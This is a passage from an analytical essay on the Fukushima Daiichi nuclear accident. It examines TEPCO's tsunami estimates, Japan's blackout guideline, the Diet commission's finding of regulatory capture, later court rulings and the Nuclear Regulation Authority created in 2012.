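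TEPCO maintains that the 2008 calculation was hypothetical, because nobody had yet developed a model of how a tsunami would start off the coast of Fukushima. Its engineers had borrowed a model from further north. This is a better reason for not building a 15.7-metre wall immediately than for taking no precautions. TEPCO asked the society to work on a suitable model only in June 2009, almost a year after Muto's decision. One of the specialists testified that he had expected the study to confirm a large tsunami, since no technical evidence contradicted the government's assessment.

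A second calculation in 2008 was based instead on the Jogan tsunami of 869 and gave a tsunami height of more than 9 metres. TEPCO set this result aside as well, because researchers had not settled where and how that tsunami began.

The company also used probabilities to justify waiting. It put the chance of a tsunami higher than the design height at roughly 1 in 10,000 per year and concluded that this added little to the risk of core damage. But Japanese risk assessments put the risk of core damage at about 1 in a million per reactor per year. If only one in ten of those tsunamis damaged a core, they would add a risk of 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times the existing estimate.

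### When NISA heard the figures

TEPCO did not tell NISA about the 15.7-metre estimate for almost three years. The agency heard about the Jogan tsunami much sooner, in 2009, when experts discussed TEPCO's interim reports. In July 2009 NISA approved those reports and left TEPCO to respond to the results of research on Jogan, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. In September TEPCO told NISA officials that its Jogan calculations gave a tsunami height of nearly 9 metres. That was below the main buildings but more than twice as high as the ground where the seawater pumps stood, and NISA did not order any protection.

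TEPCO then searched the coast for sand and mud left by the Jogan tsunami. In January 2011 it reported finding none in southern Fukushima prefecture. This was fairly weak evidence against a very large wave there, since deposits can disappear in 1,100 years.

In February 2011 the Earthquake Headquarters was preparing a new edition of its assessment, with more on ancient tsunamis. Okuyama quotes an email in which Takao told Muto that NISA might issue instructions once the new edition appeared. On 3 March, TEPCO and other power companies met officials from the education ministry, which ran the Headquarters' secretariat, and asked them to change wording that implied earthquakes like Jogan had happened repeatedly. By 8 March the officials had added a sentence saying there was not enough data to tell whether they had. TEPCO was privately trying to soften a scientific document that could have led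 to new safety requirements. A company with so much at stake should have argued for the caveat in public, even though an honest scientist might have wanted it too and the request came too late to affect the accident.

TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March, four days before the disaster. Kageyama (2012), in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*, reported for the Associated Press that regulators and utility officials had discussed a worst-case tsunami that day. NISA is less to blame for the years before that meeting because it did not know the highest estimate. But it had known since 2006 what a 10-metre wave would do and since 2009 that the design height was in doubt, and it could have demanded all of TEPCO's calculations. In a 2012 report by the Government of Japan, NISA acknowledged that it had failed to prevent a tsunami from disabling so many safety systems at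 once.

### The dispute over Unit 1

The missing earthquake reinforcements probably made little difference if the tsunami alone caused the accident, but the Diet commission disputed that it was the only cause. The commission thought the shaking might have damaged safety equipment at Unit 1, the oldest reactor, and started a small leak of cooling water. Instrument readings ruled out a large leak, but the commission argued that operators might not have noticed a small one, which could drain tens of tonnes of water over ten hours.

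Its evidence was circumstantial. Workers saw water leaking on the fourth floor of the reactor building during the earthquake. Operators had stopped the isolation condenser, an emergency cooling system that works without pumps, and some said they had been checking for leaks because the pressure was falling quickly. TEPCO said they had stopped it to avoid cooling the reactor too fast. Unit 1's safety relief valve should have opened if the pressure had risen normally, but nobody remembered hearing it open.

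The commission also questioned whether the tsunami had caused the first loss of emergency power at Unit 1. TEPCO had given 3.27 and 3.35 p.m. as the arrival times of the first two waves, but these came from a gauge about 1.5 kilometres offshore. If the second wave took a minute or two longer to reach the plant, one generator might have failed before the water arrived. In *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site*, TEPCO conceded that these were offshore times and that the gauge's clock might have been wrong, so a discrepancy of a minute or two is weak evidence that the generator failed first.

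In its report, the commission described earthquake damage as a possibility that a third party should investigate, but elsewhere wrote that the earthquake had contributed to the damage at Unit 1. Kurokawa and Ninomiya later acknowledged that the suggestion of earthquake damage rested on indirect evidence.

Later investigators mostly agreed with TEPCO. Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, examined the commission's points one by one in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014) and concluded that the tsunami had caused the loss of emergency power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) attributed the isolation condenser's failure to the same flooding, because the condenser's valves closed almost completely when the power failed. Much of the equipment is still too radioactive to inspect, so a small leak remains possible, but the accident can be explained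 without one.

### Whether firmer regulation would have prevented the accident

If the regulator had held TEPCO to the June 2009 deadline, the company would have had to settle on a tsunami height 21 months before the disaster. The outcome would have depended on the height it chose and the kind of protection it built.

A seawall built to TEPCO's 2008 tsunami estimate might not have saved the plant. The estimate of 15.7 metres was close to the 14 to 15 metres that the water reached in 2011, but it was the height at the southern end of the site. The calculated wave was much lower directly in front of the reactors, so engineers might reasonably have built a high wall in the south and a much lower one, or none, to the east. The real tsunami came over the eastern side as well. TEPCO would also have had to finish the wall in less than three years.

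Protecting the electrical equipment would have been faster and would have depended less on the exact height of the wave. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors, sealed the rooms that held the batteries and switchgear, and kept spare generators on higher ground. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 survived and helped operators shut down Units 5 and 6 safely. Those reactors were also easier to save because they stood about three metres higher and had not been running when the earthquake struck.

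Tokai Daini, a plant further down the coast, avoided a similar accident. Kitamura, who worked for the industry's safety institute, credits the protective walls that the plant's owner had built in response to tsunami warnings. But the wave there was only about 5.4 metres high, so similar walls might not have protected Fukushima Daiichi.

Better preparation might also have limited the damage after the power failed. The Investigation Committee found that the plant had no stock of the batteries, air compressors or power-supply vehicles its workers needed. TEPCO had put fire engines at all its plants by February 2008, but it had not decided who would use them to pump water into a reactor. The plant's manager raised this option at about 5.12 p.m. on 11 March, but workers did not start injecting water until about 11 hours later.

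TEPCO calculated that fuel damage in Unit 1 began at about 6.50 p.m., little more than three hours after the tsunami, so even a well-drilled crew might have failed to save that reactor. Damage began at Unit 3 on the morning of 13 March and at Unit 2 on the evening of 14 March. Trained workers with the right equipment would have had a much better chance of saving those two reactors, particularly if they had also prevented the explosion at Unit 1, which interrupted work nearby.

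Firmer regulation would probably have made the accident less severe and might have prevented it, but only if the regulator had required more than a seawall. NISA showed little sign of considering broader protection. It had left severe-accident plans to the companies, and those plans covered equipment failures and human error but not tsunamis. Even with the power to require backfitting, NISA might have ordered the wrong protection.

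### The commission and the courts

The Diet commission had to explain why the accident happened and recommend reforms, not prove that any particular person or agency had broken the law. It blamed organisations and regulatory systems rather than individuals, and concluded that the organisations had left the plant unprepared for dangers they knew about. Japan's Supreme Court has since decided two cases in favour of the people and institutions the commission criticised, but on narrower questions than the commission's.

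In June 2022 the court ruled on compensation claims against the state by about 3,700 people affected by the accident. They argued that the METI minister should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant after the 2002 earthquake assessment. To win, they had to show both that the minister's failure to act was unlawful and that it caused the accident. The court rejected the claims on the second point, by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that an order would probably have required a seawall based on the 2008 calculation, because seawalls were the usual protection at the time. The 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one in that calculation and sent water in from a different direction, so the plant would probably have flooded even with the seawall.

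The majority did not decide whether the state should have foreseen a large tsunami. It also did not find that the accident was unavoidable, because it considered what a Japanese regulator of the time would probably have ordered rather than the best protection available. Justice Mamoru Miura disagreed on this point. He thought the minister should also have required waterproofing, and that this would have prevented the accident. The commission's claim that the accident was preventable is hard to reconcile with the ruling only if one accepts that a seawall was all anyone could have expected.

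Prosecutors declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a panel of citizens used its legal power to force a criminal trial. The charge was professional negligence resulting in death and injury, mainly over the deaths of 44 people, most of them hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and the former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro. A third defendant, the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died in 2024.

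The judges in that case held that the executives had no duty to shut the plant down while its protection was improved, because the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough for them to have clearly foreseen a tsunami above 10 metres. The seismologists' disagreement supports that view. But shutting down a plant is drastic and requires much stronger evidence than sealing a battery room does. Someone can accept the acquittals and still think that TEPCO should have done more with its estimate, or that NISA should have made it do so.

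Lower courts disagreed about this less drastic kind of precaution when TEPCO's shareholders sued its former directors. In July 2022, the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company about 13 trillion yen after finding that waterproofing could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court overturned the award in June 2025 because it did not think the directors had enough reason to foresee the tsunami.

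## The missing blackout rule and the Diet commission's finding of capture

The tsunami caused a station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power, at Fukushima Daiichi. About eighteen years earlier, Japanese regulators had considered this risk and decided that plants need not prepare for a long blackout, and they had asked the power companies to write the justification. The Diet commission treated this as evidence that the industry had captured its regulators.

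### A rule for short blackouts only

In 1990 the NSC issued a guide for reviewing reactor designs. One guideline, quoted in The Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011), required reactors to be able to shut down safely and stay cool during a short loss of all AC power. In a note, the NSC told reviewers to disregard long losses because they could expect workers to repair the power lines or the emergency generators.

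American regulators had just reached the opposite conclusion. In 1988 the NRC required every plant to show that it could get through a blackout of two to eight hours without core damage. About half of the American plants had to change their equipment or procedures. The NSC set up a working group of five experts to study the question, and staff from TEPCO, Kansai Electric and a government research institute also took part. The group described the American rule in its June 1993 report. Parts of the report appear in translation in Physics Forums' *Fukushima Management and Government Performance*.

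The group wrote that in a long blackout the batteries would run out, operators would lose their instruments and controls, and the core might be damaged. But it thought such a blackout extremely unlikely and expected the power to return quickly. The longest foreign blackout it found had lasted 36 minutes, longer than the 30 minutes that the NSC's secretariat treated as the limit.

The group described a blackout as what happens when the outside supply fails and then none of the emergency generators starts. If a plant loses its outside supply once in 10 years, and each of its two generators independently fails to start once in 100 attempts, a blackout occurs about once in 100,000 years. But if a flood disables the outside supply and both generators once in 1,000 years, blackouts are about 100 times as frequent as that.

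A rule like the American one might not have saved Fukushima Daiichi. Blackout rules normally assume that the batteries still work, but the tsunami disabled those at Units 1 and 2. Unit 3's batteries lasted about a day and a half, far longer than eight hours, and its core still melted. However, American plants that could not last long enough in a blackout had to add another source of power. Engineers deciding where to put one at Unit 3 might have noticed that its switchgear and emergency generators were all in the basements of two adjoining buildings.

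### Who asked for the justification

In a document dated October 1992, the NSC's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why the guideline need not cover blackouts longer than 30 minutes, according to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). TEPCO answered that properly managed plants were safe enough and that their emergency power was reliable. The working group put TEPCO's text into its report, and the NSC did not change the guideline. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC when the document became public in June 2012, apologised and said that power companies should not have helped to write the draft.

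The companies had also objected at the group's meetings, according to a Japanese newspaper account translated by a contributor to Physics Forums. Kansai Electric said that adding long blackouts to the guideline would be "going too far", and TEPCO said that the risk of a severe accident was not especially high. In its written answer that November, TEPCO added that Japanese designs had a margin of safety over American standards.

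The English summary of the Diet commission's (NAIIC's) report mistakenly attributes the 1993 position on blackouts to NISA, which did not exist until 2001. The passage, which Nuclear Engineering International reprinted, describes NISA telling operators that they could ignore blackouts and then asking them to explain why. The commission's full Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, correctly attributes the position to the NSC. *Japan's Nuclear Village* (Kingston, 2012), an article on the industry's political influence, contains the same error as the summary.

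The NSC's part in the episode is more troubling than NISA's would have been, because the NSC was supposed to be a check on the ministry that licensed the plants. But Kurokawa and Ninomiya point out that in 1992 its secretariat belonged to the Science and Technology Agency, which the government had created in the 1950s to help promote nuclear power. The NSC therefore had much the same conflict of interest as the ministry.

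A regulator can let an industry draft technical documents without yielding to it. American utilities wrote a detailed procedure for assessing their plants under the 1988 rule, and NRC staff reviewed and approved it. The NRC had already decided that plants must withstand a blackout, and the utilities were working out how to show that theirs could. By contrast, the NSC's secretariat asked Japanese power companies for reasons not to have such a requirement.

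The industry may also have influenced the original wording. Yoshihiko Sasaki, NISA's first head, told a symposium in January 2012 that the power companies had a strong voice in drafting the guideline. His remark appears in a document on ikata-tomeru.jp (2016), a website opposed to the Ikata nuclear plant. The document only conjectures that this influence explains why the guideline was limited to short blackouts.

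### Severe-accident measures left to the companies

The NSC had already decided that companies should prepare for severe accidents voluntarily. In 1991 one of its panels wrote that these preparations depended on the operator's technical skill and had to be flexible, so safety rules should not specify what they included. The following March, the panel listed the response to a blackout as restoring the outside power supply or repairing the diesel generators.

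A court exhibit published by ikata-tomeru.jp (2016) reproduces the findings of an official inquiry that later interviewed people involved in this decision. When residents sued to cancel reactor licences, government lawyers had argued that the existing rules made plants safe enough. Officials at the NSC and the trade ministry feared that a new requirement for severe accidents would imply that those rules were deficient and the existing plants defective. It would also contradict what the government had told the courts.

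Some officials thought no measures were needed, because Japanese calculations put the risk of core damage at about 1 in a million per reactor per year, far below the International Atomic Energy Agency's target of 1 in 10,000 for existing reactors. This argument would have been reasonable only if the calculations had covered every serious danger, but the Diet commission found that the companies' severe-accident measures covered only mistakes and faults inside the plant, not earthquakes or tsunamis.

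The severe-accident equipment that plants installed voluntarily did not have to be as reliable as their ordinary safety equipment, even though workers would need it only after the ordinary equipment had failed. An earthquake could therefore destroy the backup before the ordinary equipment. The NSC knew and accepted that Japan provided only three of the five successive layers of protection that the international agency recommended.

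### How past assurances bound the regulator

A regulator that has assured a court that a plant is safe will find it awkward to order improvements. Suppose the NSC had required every plant to withstand an eight-hour blackout. Residents suing over a plant that could withstand only 30 minutes would have asked how it could have been safe the day before. The NSC could have replied that standards rise as knowledge improves, and that an acceptably safe plant can still benefit from better protection. But that reply was harder to give because officials at the NSC and the ministry had defended the licences in absolute terms.

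The Diet commission wrote that lawsuits seemed to require "infallibility" of the regulators. This made it hard for regulators to admit an old mistake and gave them their own reason to agree when a company said its existing plants needed no further measures.

The courts posed less of a threat than this suggests. Kingston counts fourteen lawsuits by residents challenging operating licences, none of which had succeeded by 2012. Higher courts overturned the only two rulings that residents had won. The regulators' refusal to concede anything may have contributed to this record, which also depended on what the courts knew. In 2005 a court found no scientific evidence that TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant stood next to an active fault. After an earthquake shut the plant down in 2007, TEPCO admitted that it had discovered the fault in 2003.

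Experts gave similar assurances. Before he chaired the NSC, Madarame testified for a power company in a 2007 lawsuit in which residents argued that two backup generators might fail at the same time. He said that worrying about such possibilities would "make it impossible to ever build anything". In February 2012, he told parliament that officials had wasted time looking for excuses not to adopt stricter international standards.

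The wish to reassure the public also limited emergency planning. In 2006 the NSC began to consider adopting international standards for protecting residents during an accident. NISA objected that the change would alarm people living near the plants, and that their anxiety might delay a programme to burn recycled plutonium in ordinary reactors. NISA was protecting the government's nuclear policy as well as the companies. The NSC failed to persuade NISA that the change would make residents safer, and in effect shelved it.

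### What the utilities wanted and how they pursued it

The power companies lobbied mainly through the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC). As members of this voluntary association, the companies could present a common position to regulators without any one of them arguing for it in public. The commission found that FEPC also approached academics, and that regulators sometimes accepted its proposals for new rules in full. It described TEPCO as using its influence behind the scenes and leaving the ministry to take responsibility.

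TEPCO feared that new safety rules would force it to shut down existing reactors for long periods, and that it could no longer defend in court its past claims about safety. When regulators moved towards compulsory severe-accident measures in about 2010, the companies repeatedly wrote in their negotiating plans that new rules should not cause problems in lawsuits or lead to backfitting that would reduce existing reactors' operating time.

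The commission found a similar bias in TEPCO's risk management. When scientists published new evidence about tsunamis, the company treated it mainly as a greater threat to its business, because it might have to pay for protection, stop its reactors or defend a lawsuit. It should have concluded that a dangerous wave was more likely than it had thought. TEPCO's managers left the danger of a severe accident to the nuclear division and did not count it among the risks they managed for the whole company.

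Limited liability may have strengthened this bias. Kingston cites the legal scholar Mark Ramseyer's argument that a utility can lose no more than its assets in an accident, and that taxpayers bear the rest. If a company is worth 5 trillion yen, an accident that does 20 trillion yen of damage costs its shareholders no more than one that does 5 trillion. But they would bear the full cost of a shutdown to install better protection. Even so, managers had good reason to be careful, because an accident could wipe out their company.

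The regulators and companies bargained over the details of new rules, but the commission found that both sides insisted that existing reactors must not stop. Within that limit, they looked for wording that both could accept. FEPC did not need to win every argument, partly because a proposal that might have closed a reactor was unlikely to get far enough for the companies to have to defeat it.

### Retirement jobs and seats on panels

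Many senior Japanese officials retire to well-paid jobs in the industries they once supervised, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". An official who hopes for such a job has a reason not to antagonise the companies, and a company that hires a former official gains a contact in the ministry. Yukio Edano, the minister in charge of METI after the accident, acknowledged that TEPCO had long reserved one of its vice-presidencies for a retired METI official. One official, who had drafted a 2010 plan to build fourteen reactors, joined TEPCO as a senior adviser in January 2011 and resigned after the appointment became controversial.

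These cases show that the ministry and the company were close, but they are weak evidence about safety regulation. The drafter of the 2010 plan had been working to expand nuclear power, which was METI's policy anyway. Neither case connects a job offer to a decision about blackouts or tsunamis.

Industry representatives could influence rules more directly by sitting on the panels that wrote them. Brookings reports that the government convened a panel in 2005 to revise nuclear standards, and 11 of its 19 members came from the industry. A panel needs people who know how plants work, and most such people will have worked for a manufacturer or a utility. But with a majority, the industry's members could outvote everyone else on how much protection was enough.

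### The American measures that stayed at NISA

The regulators also neglected a precaution that the utilities had no chance to oppose. In February 2002, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to keep equipment and train workers for an attack that cut off all their power. NISA learned of these measures, set out in a section of the order known as B.5.b, but did not pass them on to Japanese power companies.

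The Diet commission thought NISA might have prevented the accident by sharing the necessary parts of these measures, while protecting sensitive security information, and requiring companies to act on them. That is plausible because the measures assumed the loss of batteries as well as generators, which happened at Units 1 and 2. But the equipment would still have had to survive the tsunami, and workers would have had to move it across a site covered in debris.

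Capture explains this failure poorly. The companies could hardly have lobbied against measures that NISA had not told them about. Officials may have guessed how the companies would react, but secrecy, or a belief that such an attack would not happen in Japan, could explain NISA's silence just as well. As with the unheeded warning from Davis-Besse, the regulator had useful information and failed to get it to the people who needed it.

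### How the Diet commission reached its verdict

Parliament gave the commission unusual independence. The commission was the first inquiry of its kind in Japan's constitutional history, and its ten members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, a former diplomat, a journalist and a resident of the affected area. They started work in December 2011 and reported in July 2012.

The commission had the legal power to demand documents and used it for 13 sets of material. It could also ask a joint council of both houses to use parliament's investigative powers, but never needed to, because every witness it required cooperated. Its members and staff held more than 900 hours of interviews with 1,167 people, counting each person once per interview. They questioned 38 leading figures at public meetings, made more than 2,000 requests for material, and received survey answers from 10,633 residents and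 2,415 workers.

The commission's evidence is impressively broad, but some of it is more relevant to capture than the rest. The surveys show how badly the authorities handled the evacuation, but little about how FEPC influenced a guideline in 1993. The commission relied mainly on interviews and on documents from the regulators and the industry to trace that influence. The October 1992 request is particularly valuable because its writer had no reason to expect the accident or the inquiry.

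The commission concluded that the regulators and the regulated had reversed their roles. TEPCO faced no competition, knew more about its plants than the regulators did, and had close ties to METI. It used these advantages to delay or weaken new rules. The regulators allowed this because they lacked expertise, wanted to protect their earlier decisions, and worked within a government that was promoting nuclear power. The commission's English summary called this a typical example of capture, in which oversight of the industry "effectively ceases", while the Japanese report used a word meaning "collapse".

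### Applying the strict definition

Carpenter and Moss first require a benchmark for the public interest. Carpenter suggests the statute's purpose, which works badly here because the commission found that Japan's nuclear laws put the promotion of nuclear power ahead of people's safety. An official who kept reactors running could claim to be doing what the law intended. A better benchmark is the regulators' job of preventing serious accidents, together with the precautions that other countries had found practicable. The NSC's working group accepted that a long blackout could damage a core and knew that American plants had to prepare for one.

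Regulators moved policy away from that benchmark and towards what the companies wanted several times. The NSC kept its narrow blackout guideline and left severe-accident measures voluntary, and NISA later tolerated TEPCO's delays in addressing earthquake and tsunami risks. These decisions span almost two decades and two regulators, so they form a pattern, unlike the single delayed requirement for instruments in the United States.

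The evidence of industry action is also much stronger than in the American case. Power companies objected to a blackout requirement, and one of them wrote text that the working group adopted. The companies' negotiating plans from about 2010 were concerned with lawsuits and lost operating time, which have little to do with whether a rule would protect the public. Opposition alone would be weaker evidence, because a company might oppose a costly rule while sincerely believing that its plants are safe.

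Causation is the weakest part of the case. The NSC's secretariat asked TEPCO to justify a conclusion it apparently already favoured, and officials had their own reasons not to contradict what they had told the courts. They might have left the guideline unchanged even if TEPCO had kept quiet. The evidence of intent is strongest for the 2010 lobbying, but the accident happened too soon afterwards to tell whether the lobbying would have succeeded.

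Capture in the strict sense is probable in Japan, but the evidence did not establish it for the NRC of 1979. Carpenter and Moss require only that the companies plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. The companies' objections, the text they wrote and their persistent lobbying probably did that, even though the regulators were already inclined to agree.

The claim that oversight effectively ceased goes too far. The NSC and NISA began the backcheck in 2006. Regulators were also moving towards compulsory severe-accident measures when FEPC lobbied them in 2010, and FEPC would not have needed to lobby them if oversight had ended. Regulators could also act against the industry under public scrutiny. Kingston describes how the ministry warned TEPCO about a whistleblower who reported in 2000 that the company had falsified repair records, but shut down all of TEPCO's reactors for inspection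 after the press exposed the falsification.

### Japanese culture or a common problem

Critics noticed that the commission's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, had explained the accident differently in English and Japanese. His English preface called it a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed "reflexive obedience", reluctance to question authority and other conventions of Japanese culture. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have done the same. Scientific American called this preface "curiously abstract". In the Japanese preface, he wrote that capture had developed as politicians, officials and companies pursued a common national policy, under nearly fifty years of rule by one party. He also mentioned a Japanese mindset there, but mainly meant the habit of taking lifetime employment and promotion by seniority for granted.

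In *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?*, the economic commentator Nobuo Ikeda attacks the cultural explanation. He points out that capture is a general economic idea and that American power companies lobby more intensely than Japanese ones. If the cause were peculiar to Japan, other countries could assume that their own plants were safe. This is a good objection to the English preface, because American regulators also left safety questions unresolved and accepted a company's case for delay, which Japanese obedience cannot explain.

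The objection does little to weaken the finding of capture, because the commission's evidence about FEPC, litigation and the blackout guideline does not depend on the preface. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of four inquiries into the accident, disregards the preface because it was the chairman's own message and some members may not have agreed with it. Culture may still have mattered in a narrower way. Officials who expect to spend their whole careers in one ministry have a strong reason not to expose a predecessor's mistake, but that reason comes from their terms of employment and could arise in any country with similar terms.

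### The dispute over radiation standards

Ikeda accepts that the industry captured the regulators and that TEPCO was grossly negligent, but he rejects one of the commission's examples. The commission wrote that power companies had tried to steer research towards finding radiation less harmful, and experts towards looser protection. Ikeda replies that he knows of no researcher who presented flawed findings as a result. He also argues that most radiation biologists consider the international recommendations too strict, and that the commission assumed the opposite without checking.

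If the recommendations were too strict, a campaign to relax them could have served the public as well as the companies. It would then fail the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test, no matter how hard the companies lobbied. Ikeda bases his claim about what most biologists think on papers collected by his own organisation, and the commission cited an international consensus that risk rises in proportion to dose even at low levels. An attempt to steer scientists is objectionable even if it fails, because a regulator needs to know which findings the industry has tried to influence. The example is better evidence of what the companies wanted than of harm to the public, and the case for capture is strong enough without it.

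### Ignorance as a cause or an alternative

The commission named lack of expertise as one reason the regulators were captured. Brookings treats poor expertise and capture as separate kinds of failure, although it found both in Japan. Both approaches can be right, because ignorance can make regulators easier to influence, but it can also lead them to miss a danger when no one has influenced them.

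More capable staff at NISA might have noticed that the civil engineers' method for estimating tsunamis relied on too short a historical record. In the blackout case, however, the working group already understood the danger and knew about the American rule, so more knowledge would have helped less than a willingness to overrule the companies.

### Where other inquiries put the weight

Other investigators gave capture a smaller role or did not use the term. The government's Investigation Committee emphasised that NISA was overstretched and short of expertise. A study by the US National Academies discussed the accident in terms of safety culture, meaning how an organisation leads its people to put safety first. A poor safety culture can develop without any lobbying, so it takes less evidence to establish than capture does. TEPCO maintained that the tsunami had been unforeseeable, the explanation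 that best protected the company.

*Lessons From Fukushima* compared four reports on the accident, from the cabinet's inquiry, the Diet commission, a private foundation and TEPCO. It found some bias in them but broad agreement on the basic problems. Kingston goes further and argues that all of them except TEPCO's showed capture to be central to the accident, but he defines capture more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do, as regulators deferring to the industry's wishes.

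The difference in emphasis affects which reforms seem necessary. More training and a larger staff would help regulators who do not understand a danger, but would not have been enough in 1992, when the NSC's secretariat knew what a long blackout could do and asked the companies for reasons to ignore it.

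## Japan's new nuclear regulator since 2012

Japan's parliament passed the law creating a new nuclear regulator in June 2012, about two weeks before the Diet commission reported. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA and the NSC that September. Lawmakers hoped to protect it from capture by changing which ministry it belonged to, where its staff could work after leaving, how it held meetings with companies and what it could order them to do. The NRA has since refused to approve one reactor and kept others shut, but for years it failed to notice that a utility was giving it manipulated earthquake data.

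### The new design

The NRA comes under the Environment Ministry instead of METI and has the same legal status as Japan's competition authority. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Trustworthiness of Nuclear Energy Questioned* (2021) explains that this status lets the NRA's five commissioners grant or refuse permits on their own authority, without pressure from other ministries or a new government. One of the first commissioners was Kunihiko Shimazaki, the seismologist who had refused to rule out a great tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

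The environment minister controls the NRA secretariat's budget and staff appointments. In the United States and France, the legislature reviews the nuclear regulator's budget and the head of the agency decides how to spend it. The Environment Ministry has less reason than METI to want reactors running, so the conflict of interest is smaller than NISA's was. But the arrangement still gives the government some influence over the people who prepare the commissioners' decisions.

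The law's "no-return rule" barred NRA staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power, because an official on loan from METI who expected to go back there would have a reason not to obstruct its policies. But the NRA needed experienced people immediately, and most of them already worked for the government, so the law allowed exceptions on "unavoidable grounds" for the first five years. These exceptions weakened the rule while the NRA was writing its standards and judging the first applications.

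The old regulators had also depended on the industry for expertise. Before the accident, a government body that supported NISA's inspections used checklists almost identical to ones the utilities had drafted, and many of its employees had come from utilities or reactor builders. The NRA absorbed this body in 2014. Two years later, reviewers from the International Atomic Energy Agency criticised the inspectors' training and their lack of free access to plants. The NRA sent staff to train with the American NRC, and the reviewers reported good progress in January 2020. A senior TEPCO official also told the Sasakawa Peace Foundation that the inspectors had become more competent.

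To prevent private lobbying, the NRA opened its meetings with companies to the public and published records of them. Its first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, thought that companies "couldn't say anything peculiar" with the public watching. Officials can still talk in private beforehand. Japanese newspapers reported in 2020 that commissioners and staff had privately settled their policy on volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's plants before discussing it in public.

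New safety rules took effect in July 2013. They made severe-accident measures compulsory and let the NRA require backfitting at existing plants, a power NISA had lacked. Plants also had a deadline for building protected backup facilities in case of a terrorist attack. When Kyushu Electric missed the deadline at its Sendai plant, the NRA made both reactors stop in 2020 until the work was complete. Under NISA, by contrast, TEPCO had kept its reactors running while it put off its backcheck.

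### The recommendations parliament did not carry out

The Diet commission recommended a permanent parliamentary committee to oversee the new regulator. The committee would call the regulator to regular hearings and track whether the government carried out the commission's proposals. The commission also wanted the regulator to report to parliament on how it made its decisions, and proposed further independent commissions to investigate questions the first had left open.

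Parliament did little of this at first. Kurokawa and Ninomiya reported that by 2018 the lower house had called the commission's members to only one hearing and the upper house had taken no substantial action. In May 2017, the lower house gave its special committee on nuclear issues a seven-member advisory board with Kurokawa as chairman. He welcomed the board as the beginning of a long process.

Parliament also did not plan to review the accident again after ten years. Asia Pacific Initiative, a think tank, did so in its *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*. Shuya Nomura, a former member of the Diet commission, told its investigators that he and his colleagues would have liked to do the same but needed legal authority to meet. The dispute over earthquake damage at Unit 1 went largely to the NRA instead of a third party.

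The lower house now handles nuclear regulation in a committee that also deals with reconstruction after the 2011 earthquake. Its members can ask the NRA's chairman difficult questions, as they did several times in late 2026. But these hearings depend on individual politicians and their staff, most of whom cannot check a technical answer.

### Approvals, a refusal and a ban

The Sendai reactors restarted in 2015 and two at Takahama followed early in 2016, though a court soon stopped the Takahama reactors until 2017. Progress was slow after that, and in late 2019 Japan was running 8 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, a sixth of what it had before the accident, according to *Governing nuclear safety in Japan after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (2020). By September 2026, 15 of the country's 54 pre-accident reactors had restarted and 17 were at some stage of the restart review, according to World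 Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

In November 2024 the NRA rejected Japan Atomic Power Company's application to restart Unit 2 at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast. It was the first reactor the NRA had turned down under the 2013 rules. The rules forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault, and the company could not rule out that a nearby fault was active and ran beneath the reactor. The NRA had earlier interrupted the review because the company had rewritten its descriptions of drilling samples. The company said it would survey the site further and apply again.

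The NRA refused to let Tsuruga restart because the company had failed to show that the site was safe, whereas at Davis-Besse the burden of proof had fallen on the NRC, which had struggled with it. The NRA had the easier decision, since Tsuruga was already shut and a refusal cut off no electricity.

The NRA has also acted against TEPCO. It approved two reactors at the company's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2017. In 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room, and inspectors later found that TEPCO had left broken intruder detectors without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the NRA forbade TEPCO to move nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. It lifted the ban in December 2023, and TEPCO restarted Unit 6 in January 2026 after the prefecture's governor agreed.

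A regulator under the industry's control would have had little reason to impose a ban of more than two and a half years on TEPCO, the country's best-known utility. But public anger at the company made the ban easier to impose, and neither case shows how the NRA treats a company that is popular with the government.

### The vote on reactors older than 60 years

After the Fukushima accident, parliament limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20. In 2022 the government proposed not to count time a reactor had spent shut down for safety reviews or because of court orders. A reactor that had been idle for 12 years for these reasons could then run until 72 years after it first started. METI would decide on extensions, while the NRA would check reactors for ageing after 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

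On 13 February 2023 the commissioners approved the safety side of this plan by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it, saying that no new scientific finding had prompted the change and that it did not make plants safer. He also objected that a longer safety review would now let an old reactor run to a greater age. One commissioner who voted in favour complained that an outside deadline had rushed them. Parliament passed the law that May, and it took full effect in June 2025.

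The majority could reasonably argue that a reactor's condition matters more than its age, and that how long the country wants to use nuclear power is a question for politicians. Regular checks might catch problems that a fixed limit would miss. How the decision was made is more worrying. In December 2022 a citizens' group revealed that the NRA's staff had discussed the change privately with METI officials before the commissioners took it up. The NRA's separation from METI and its open meetings should have prevented such private talks.

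Utilities stood to earn more from plants they had already paid for. But the known pressure on the NRA came from the government, so under Carpenter and Moss's definition this would be capture only if the industry had deliberately caused that pressure.

### Twenty earthquake waves at Hamaoka

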